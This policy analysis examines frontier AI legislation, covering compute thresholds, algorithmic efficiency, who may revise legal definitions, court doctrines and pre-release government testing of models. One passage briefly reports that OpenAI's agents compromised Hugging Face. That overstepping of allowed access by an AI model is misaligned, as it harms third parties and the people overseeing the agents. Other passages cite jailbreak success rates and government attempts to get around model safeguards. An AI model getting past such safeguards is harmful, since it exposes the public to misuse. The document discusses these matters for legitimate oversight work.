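A model that fails to break into a network during a test may still be able to do it with more time or better tools, so only a success is conclusive. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a model succeeds at an attack once in every 20 tries on average, ten test runs would miss the ability about 60% of the time. An attacker who made 100 runs would almost certainly succeed at least once. Those runs would cost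 $16,800 at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy.

An opponent of capability thresholds could conclude that they cover only the models that testers happen to observe showing a dangerous capability. Supporters can answer that Congress may put the burden of proof on the developer. The data from the novice trial do not prove that the models of mid-2025 doubled a novice's chance of success, so the government would lose if it had to prove a doubling. But the data also do not rule out a doubling with 95% confidence, so if developers had to meet that standard, none of those models could be sold.

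It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers because they have the model, the records and the money for testing, and a half-hearted test would no longer help them. But nobody can prove that a model completely lacks an ability, so a strict version of the rule would ban every model above the compute threshold. Congress would have to set a standard that a company could meet, including how hard testers must try to draw out the ability and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

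A developer could instead concede that its model is dangerous and show that its safeguards work, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra. That evidence has limits too. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model, although separate filters and monitoring might still stop them. Developers of open-weight models could hardly use this argument, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

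The burden also depends on who makes the finding. In an ordinary civil suit, the government has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Courts usually uphold an agency's finding of fact if substantial evidence supports it, which is a lower standard. Astra's working exploits would probably meet both standards, but the novice trial would probably meet neither unless Congress told the agency to act whenever it could not rule the danger out.

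## How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Several of the bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure Biden chose for his executive order in October 2023. A fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways. As computing power grows, more models exceed it, including many that are far from the frontier. And as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

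### How many models exceed the lines

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list that runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI calls speculative. Eight have no figure because their developers disclosed too little. Epoch AI's method for inferring a model's compute from its test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An agency therefore could not apply a threshold reliably from public information and would need companies to report their compute.

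The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 if past trends continue. Developers would then add about 200 models in three years, or more than one a week. The projections for the same dates are about 10 and 61 if investment levels off, and about 80 and 528 if it booms.

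That would hardly matter under a law that required only a short report on each model, but it would be a serious problem under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have government experts test every covered model. If a new model arrived every week, the testers would not have time for anything like the eight-week novice trial, so they would have to skip most models or rely on much quicker tests.

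The number of models covered by law could be even higher. Epoch AI counts only notable models that involved a new training run, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it as one. The FRONTIER Act adds later training to the original total, which could make every retrained version of a large open-weight model a covered model. On the other hand, the middle scenario assumes that the compute used for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and that somebody builds a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030, which investors may not fund.

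The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar growth rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute used in one year's largest training run would be less than 1% of the compute used in the largest run three years later.

### The same ability for less compute

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a developer needs:

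C(t) = C(0) ÷ r^t

If r is 3, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years from now. If r is 6, it will take 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Published estimates of r run from about 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
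| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Three years have passed since Biden's order. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations with 2023 methods now needs about as many as DeepSeek-V3's main training run. A model trained with 10^26 operations today would also be much more capable than one trained with that many in 2023. This does not prove that dangerous models now fall below the threshold, because nobody had trained a model that large by October 2023 or shown that one would be dangerous.

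### Why the estimates differ

The estimate of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which studied language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and an estimate of 3 times a year based on the falling price of using open models.

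In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They measured how much ability rose with compute among models that shared the same training methods, then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that these improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 6 each year, but it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implies a factor of 4 and another 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

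The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates strict limits on AI development. For each of several scores on a general index of ability, the analysis tracks the least compute that any model has used so far to reach that score. This minimum falls by a median factor of 16 a year across scores, and by a weighted average of about 60.

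These figures are uncertain. In the full version of the post, the rate was a factor of about 2 per year at one score and about 30,000 at another. A critic replied that results this scattered show the method is unreliable, and that developers may have trained later models to do well on the tests. The post's overall guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. MIRI measured how fast anyone can catch up with an existing model using less compute. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the outputs of the model they are copying. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models built that way, to isolate the effect of better methods. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because a model that learned from a larger model how to help make a virus is just as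 dangerous as one that learned by itself. That is a reason to expect a rate above 3, even if MIRI's numbers are too unstable to adopt.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress. The researchers removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved little compute. The big savings came from two changes that help more as models get larger, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At small scale, the researchers could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year, compared with the 22,000 times in Ho's 2024 paper.

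If they are right, the table overstates the later declines, because savings would shrink as developers moved to smaller training runs. But their experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated to about 10^23, a thousandth of 10^26. They also did not test improvements in training data or in post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain much of the gain. It gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The best guess seems a reasonable planning figure, but legislators should give the range at least as much weight.

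### What a training total leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason through problems before answering then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $22 million to match a model that would have cost $202 million to train.

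According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training if the earlier trend had continued. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, both models fell below 10^26, and a threshold set there would have missed OpenAI's best model at the time. But GPT-4.5 would have been above the threshold if its true figure were just 1.6 times the estimate.

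Epoch AI expected the link between training compute and ability to recover somewhat. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget.

A training total also excludes the computation a model does when it is used, such as writing out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and did better on tests. But it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer. The capacity for such computation is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity itself grew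 2.6 times.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could use 3 × 10^24 operations to reproduce most of the abilities of a model trained with 10^26. In principle, a law could close this gap by counting the original model's compute toward the copy's total, but officials would have to find out whose outputs the developer had used, and publicly available information often does not show that.

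Distillation can bring a small model close to what a larger one can already do, but it does not give the small model abilities that no larger model has. This limit supports the case for compute thresholds, because the first model with a dangerous ability may still be large enough to exceed them, even if the models distilled from it are not.

### How long a lead lasts

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026. Juniper, the imaginary model from earlier, would go on sale in June. If that lag held, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills by the following January. Epoch AI has not shown that the lag is the same for biology.

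Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes more broadly that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. A license for Juniper might then delay unrestricted access to its capabilities by only months, though defenders could use that time to repair software. The law might still cover the open model, since its developer might also have used more than 10^26 operations. If the developer used fewer, the short lag would leave officials little time to notice the model.

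### Tests age too

A threshold based on a test score avoids the problem of cheaper training, but the test can become too easy. Ho and colleagues use a simple formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. On a test with a slope of 8, chosen for illustration, the best score would climb from 10% to 90% in one year. The test would barely distinguish weak models from one another before that year, or strong models from one another afterwards.

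The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did before the year ended.

An old test can still show that a model has a particular skill. If the ability to take over Zero Energy is dangerous, it remains dangerous when every new model has it, at least until defenders improve their networks. But a law that used the test to pick out the few most dangerous models would soon cover every new model. Congress could define the dangerous ability in the statute and let testers replace the tests, so the legal standard would outlast any one benchmark.

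### How often to review the number

The right interval between reviews depends on how much error Congress would accept. If it wanted a review before the compute needed for a given ability had fallen tenfold, it would need one about every two years at the slow estimate of a threefold fall each year. It would need one every year if the fall were tenfold, and about every six months if it were sixtyfold. Growth in the largest training runs suggests a similar timetable, since at fivefold growth a year they become ten times larger in about 17 months. An annual review would suit the middle estimates, with an earlier one if a much smaller model matched the most capable models.

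Reviewers would face pressure both to lower the threshold and to raise it. To keep covering the same ability after three years of sixfold annual gains, they would have to lower it from 10^26 to about 4.6 × 10^23. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, so a threshold that low could cover hundreds of models. Reviewers would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models small, but increasingly capable models would then fall below it.

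Officials would also need evidence about models both above and below the threshold. If a bill covers only models above it, developers of smaller models have no duty to report, so officials might learn of a small, dangerous model only after somebody published or misused it. They could test popular open-weight models themselves, but they would not know about a small model that a company used only internally.

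## Who should be able to change the definition, and how?

Only Congress can change a number in a statute, unless the statute lets someone else do it. The federal bills divide that power differently. In one, an agency can only advise Congress. In another, an agency can write a new definition, but Congress has to approve it. In the FRONTIER Act, an official can raise the numbers without Congress's approval but cannot lower them.

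### The clauses in Congress

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy "may, by a rule, propose a new definition" of the systems the bill covers, but the new definition takes effect only after "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, and the President can veto it.

The Secretary could propose a lower or higher number, or a definition based on capability. But the bill sets no schedule for proposals and no deadline for a vote. It also does not protect the resolution from a filibuster, so ending debate in the Senate would usually take 60 votes. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats in the Senate that meets in January, so even if every Democrat supported a new definition, at least four Republicans would have to join them to reach 60.

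This clause gives Congress no new legal power, since Congress can already rewrite the definition at any time. It would be useful in practice because members would receive a finished text from the department that had been testing the models.

The 2024 Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which has lapsed, would have given officials even less power to change the definition. Its "Alternate definition" clause only requires the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress "recommended changes, if any" at least every two years, although the main definition applies "except as provided" in that clause, which suggests that the clause could replace it. The Secretary would have had to base the recommendations on models' capabilities to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Commerce could still have recommended a compute threshold, but it would have had to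 justify the number by what models of that size could do.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives text), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending figures, but only Congress could lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the figures, decide "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the decision and the reasons for it. A new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published and applies only to duties that arise from then on.

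The rest of the provision would better fit a power to raise or lower the thresholds. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The 180-day delay is also most useful to companies that a new rule would bring under the law, because companies released from the law hardly need time to prepare.

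One can defend on democratic grounds a power to raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it frees companies from duties, while lowering it imposes duties that carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, so perhaps elected members should decide whether to lower it. A start-up would also know that no official could bring it under the law. The drawback is that officials could correct a threshold that covers too many models but not one that covers too few. If a biennial review found the threshold too high, the Under Secretary could publish that finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

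The content of the duties would be easier to change than the coverage. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year and could tighten or loosen them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking power as a whole "narrow".

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan's revision of the bill makes changes on preemption, incident reporting, and AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would let officials lower the threshold.

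Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs calls it "built to adapt as the technology changes" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That phrase could describe any of these procedures, including one in which officials only advise. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, with a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).)

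Who can change the definition would matter more under Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Whoever held that power would decide which companies needed permission to release a model, not only which had to file reports.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature then decides whether to act.

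California's department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how easy the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that the developer is covered. Those criteria favor compute or revenue over capability, so California's officials and the Commerce Department under the 2024 bill could have studied the same models and recommended very different definitions. California's department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold, California might raise its own.

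*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. An annual review suits that aim, as long as developers below the threshold also produce some evidence.

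The European Union's AI Act gives more power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission can raise or lower the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, a rule the legislation authorizes it to make. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the rule within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

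The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the models the Act is aimed at. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the designation.

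### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose a large company trains a model called Sprig with 5 × 10^24 operations, partly on a much larger model's answers. That is a twentieth of 10^26 and half the European figure. The company's revenue and AI spending meet every financial test. In March, university researchers show that Sprig gives novices as much help with a dangerous virus as Juniper did. Assume each law is already in force and officials want each one to cover Sprig.

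One year is an optimistic estimate for completing any federal rule. Under the usual procedure, notice and comment, an agency must publish a proposal, invite public comments, and respond to the important ones in the final rule. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average and about one year at the fastest. After Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its rule on quarterly reports from AI developers.

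| Procedure | Who makes the change | Time to cover Sprig |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress and the president enact | At least a year for the rule, then as long as Congress takes |
| 2024 Act (lapsed) | Commerce Secretary recommends; Congress and the president enact | Up to two years for the recommendation, then as long as Congress takes |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Under Secretary, for increases only | Never by rule; Congress would have to amend the law |
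| FRONTIER Act, if rules could also lower the line | Under Secretary | At least 18 months |
| California's SB 53 | Department recommends; legislature and governor enact | About 10 to 22 months |
| EU AI Act, new threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | About 9 to 12 months |
| EU AI Act, designation of one model | Commission | About 2 to 6 months |

These are rough estimates. The California range depends on whether legislators wait for the department's next report in January. If they passed a bill by September without waiting for the report, the change would normally take effect the following January, ten months after the discovery. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote. The European estimates assume that the Commission needs about six months to draft and consult on a new threshold, and less to assess one model.

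The 18-month figure for a two-way FRONTIER Act is the sum of a one-year rule and the 180-day delay. If the Under Secretary did nothing until a review due two years later, the total could reach three and a half years. The 180-day delay alone is about as long as the current lag between open-weight models and the best closed models in cybersecurity.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would not cover Sprig either, because the bill's threshold is $100 million in computing. At the rental price used earlier, Sprig's training run would cost about $8.6 million, so rental prices would have to rise almost twelvefold before the bill covered it.

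Congress can act much faster than the table suggests when enough members agree, and they might agree after an attack with Sprig. But the federal procedures would be most useful before an attack, when the evidence is a laboratory result and members are busy with other matters. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process", according to Saxena.

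### What the courts allow

Congress can let an agency revise a threshold, but four lines of Supreme Court decisions affect how it should write the clause.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and can no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. The Court also recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

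Both parts of that decision would apply to the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would choose the number, because the bill refers to the level that the Under Secretary "determines is best calculated" to cover dangerous models. Whether the Under Secretary may lower the number depends on what the statute means, so a court would decide that without deferring to the department. The court would probably reject an argument that the duty to set the right level implies a power to lower it, because "increase" appears in both the grant of authority and the review clause.

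Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity production away from coal. An express power to lower a compute threshold would be much safer from such a challenge than a vague power to "update" a law, but it might still not support a drastic change. If an agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations, it would bring hundreds of models under the law, and a court might doubt that Congress had agreed to that. Congress could reduce this doubt by setting a range for the threshold, such as 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

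The Constitution also forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power altogether. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld, by six votes to three, a program in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contributions that phone companies pay to subsidize service. The program was constitutional because Congress had given the FCC a general policy to follow and limits to respect, and Congress did not have to cap the amount in dollars. The FRONTIER Act's criteria look sufficient by that standard, since they specify the threshold's purpose and the factors for the Under Secretary to consider. Given the three dissents, a careful drafter would still add numerical limits.

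*INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how Congress can supervise the agency afterwards. The immigration service had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by itself, as a statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore could not copy the European procedure, in which one institution alone can block a new threshold. A clause letting the Senate or one of its committees veto the Under Secretary's rule would be unconstitutional.

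Hawley and Blumenthal's clause avoids the problem because it requires a new law for every change. A less demanding option is to let the agency's rule take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already allows this for most federal rules, with a fast procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. However, the president can veto such a resolution, and would normally want to protect a rule from his own administration. If Congress and the president disagree, the new definition therefore stands, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's clause would keep the old one.

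### Speed, expertise and pressure

The argument for letting an agency change the definition is that it could act faster than Congress and would know more about the technology. Its staff could track how much compute developers need to reproduce a given capability and propose a new threshold every year. Few members of Congress could judge whether that threshold should be 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^24 operations.

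An agency has that expertise only if Congress pays for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office only in a definition. The earlier discussion draft of the Great American AI Act authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts. Without such experts, an Under Secretary would probably have to rely on developers' accounts of what a given amount of compute can do.

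Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the Senate would not vote on the person who could raise the thresholds. The 2024 bill would have put its review office under an official nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and it required that official to have national security experience.

Companies would have strong reasons to press Commerce for a higher threshold, and the department recently relaxed a technical restriction on chip sales after similar pressure. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lobbying may not explain the whole decision, since the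 administration could also have had trade and diplomatic reasons.

Commerce can also tighten its rules quickly. On 16 November it issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. *The New York Times* had reported officials' suspicions about a major Nvidia customer 18 days earlier, although staff may have started work on the rule before then. Export control law exempts such rules from notice and comment. The FRONTIER Act would require notice and comment for every regulation, so officials could not move as fast even if Congress let them lower the threshold.

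An agency might also widen the definition for bad reasons, such as punishing a company that had criticized the president. A compute threshold offers some protection because it applies to every company above it, but the power to designate a single model offers less. When Commerce suspended two Anthropic models by private letter in June, it gave the company no details of its concern. If Congress allowed designations, it could require published reasons where secrecy permits, a chance to reply, and quick court review.

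Legislators are also subject to pressure. A company that wants to keep the definition unchanged has an easier task in Congress than in an agency, because it only has to stop a bill at one of several stages. If a threshold must be lowered regularly to keep covering the same abilities, requiring a new law each time favors developers whose models fall just below it.

Predictability is a better argument for leaving changes to Congress, but it applies mainly to general changes to the compute threshold. A developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and it should know beforehand whether the law will cover the result. The FRONTIER Act's delay and its rule against retroactive duties would serve that purpose well. They are less suitable for a model like Sprig, which has already shown a specific danger, because a 180-day warning period would give its developer time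 to publish the weights.

Congress could therefore treat the two situations differently. It could let the agency raise or lower the general threshold within a range, after notice and comment and a delay. For a single model with demonstrated dangerous abilities, it could allow an immediate designation that expired after perhaps 180 days unless the agency completed a fuller process. This designation would cover Sprig faster than any of the federal bills would, and the expiry date would limit the damage if officials were wrong. But someone outside the company would first have to discover what Sprig can do.

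### Sunset clauses

The testing program in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a sunset clause, so it would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Every year until then, the Energy Secretary would send Congress an updated plan for permanent oversight, including strategies to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

Seven years is far too long to wait before correcting a compute threshold. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 after seven years. The sunset is better used to judge whether the whole program has been worthwhile.

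The clause also has a drafting problem. It ends the program but not the separate ban that bars developers outside the program from releasing covered models. Read literally, the bill would then forbid every release of a covered model, because no developer could participate in a program that no longer existed. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the dispute by ending the ban on the same day as the program.

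With any sunset, the side that benefits from the lapse only has to block renewal. With a seven-year sunset on federal testing, that side would be the opponents of testing. The sunset in the Great American AI Act draft would have favored supporters of state regulation instead. According to Saxena, the draft would have displaced state laws on how companies build models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. The European Commission's power to amend its threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so inaction keeps the power in place.

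Congress could apply the same idea to the compute threshold itself. A statute might halve it each year unless the agency found, with published reasons, that the lower figure would cover too many harmless models. Congress would have approved the schedule in advance, so the reductions would need no further vote. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, halving would be too slow, but still better than a fixed threshold. The main objection is that small developers would come under the law merely because an agency missed its deadline.

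### Broad standards with the detail left to evaluators

Congress could also put a broad standard in the statute and let specialists decide how to apply it. The FRONTIER Act does this for the largest developers, whose safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

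Private assessors, called independent verification organizations, would choose the benchmarks and methods for judging this. To get a license, an assessor would have to show the Under Secretary how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete, and could consult expert panels. If every new model passed a test, an assessor could therefore replace the test without waiting for a new law or regulation.

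Courts have long been wary of laws that give government power to private bodies. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC relied on a private company to estimate how much money the phone subsidy needed, and the Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC kept the final decision. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would report to the Under Secretary and recommend corrections. That role is easier to defend than letting a private firm's finding automatically block a model.

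A standard this broad leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. Two assessors could weigh the same model's medical benefits against its biological risks and reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could seek out the more lenient assessor. The Under Secretary's rules on minimum requirements for assessments could reduce these differences, but would make the standard less flexible.

The FRONTIER Act's standard would also not apply to Sprig, because the assessors examine only developers' frontier models and Sprig is below the compute threshold. To cover Sprig, Congress would have to use a broad standard to decide which models the law covers too, for example by including any general-purpose model that an agency shows can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Congress would then not have to update the threshold when training became cheaper, but a small developer could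 no longer be sure from its compute records that the law did not apply.

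## Should the government test models itself before release?

Officials can act on a dangerous model like Sprig only after somebody outside the company learns what it can do. The government already tests some models before release, but only when their developers agree. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give CAISI models with limited guardrails or none, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

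CAISI's reviews include attempts to get around a model's safety systems. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

Ten House members led by Representative Don Beyer argued in September that companies' own reports and evaluations were not enough. They pointed out that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had compromised Hugging Face, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Four current proposals would require testing, but they differ on who should do it and whether a bad result should block release.

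### A testing program in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up a program for testing AI models. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it asked for, including model weights, so that it could run standardized and classified tests. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and "blind" evaluations, which presumably means testers wouldn't know whose model they were testing.

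The developer would then receive a report on the risks. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, which helps explain why it sets no standard that models must pass.

It also sets no deadline for the tests. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company may release a model if it is participating in the program and has supplied what the department asked for. If the department spent six months testing Juniper, the company could argue that it had met both conditions and release the model in June as planned. Officials could reply that a company has not participated until the tests are finished, but then a slow test would block the release indefinitely. Congress could settle this by saying whether release must wait for the report, and for how long.

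The bill also delays the program's start by up to 90 days without delaying the duty to join. Under a literal reading, a company that already sells a covered model would owe at least $90 million for failing to join a program that did not yet exist. A court would be unlikely to enforce that penalty, but one added sentence in the bill could prevent the dispute.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the Secretary would have about nine months of test results by then. The recommendations would cover certification, licensing, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and perhaps a new agency. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". This provision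 requires only options, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls it perhaps the bill's most controversial clause.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill as a first step but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask about the run, but only if officials know about it. Requiring developers to notify the department before training would close most of that gap.

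Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says testing before deployment is important but not enough, and he wants developers to report harmful incidents afterwards. Biometric Update notes that the bill has no standing system for such reports and relies on the department's annual updates to Congress.

### Thirty days at the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer told CBS News that the government should test new models itself and say "'This is OK' or 'Make these changes'" before release (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*).

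MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the procedure. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a model, a developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

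Suppose Juniper's developer submits the model on 1 May. The NSA must finish testing by 31 May, or by 30 June if it takes the extension. If it recommends better filters for questions about viruses, the developer has to install them before release. If the NSA has not finished by 30 June, the developer can release Juniper in July without changes.

The NSA would probably still find Juniper's virus problem, because the company would have to hand over information about its own safety tests. The deadline matters more for dangers the company has not found, which usually take the longest to detect. A developer that tested carelessly would also give the NSA less information to start from.

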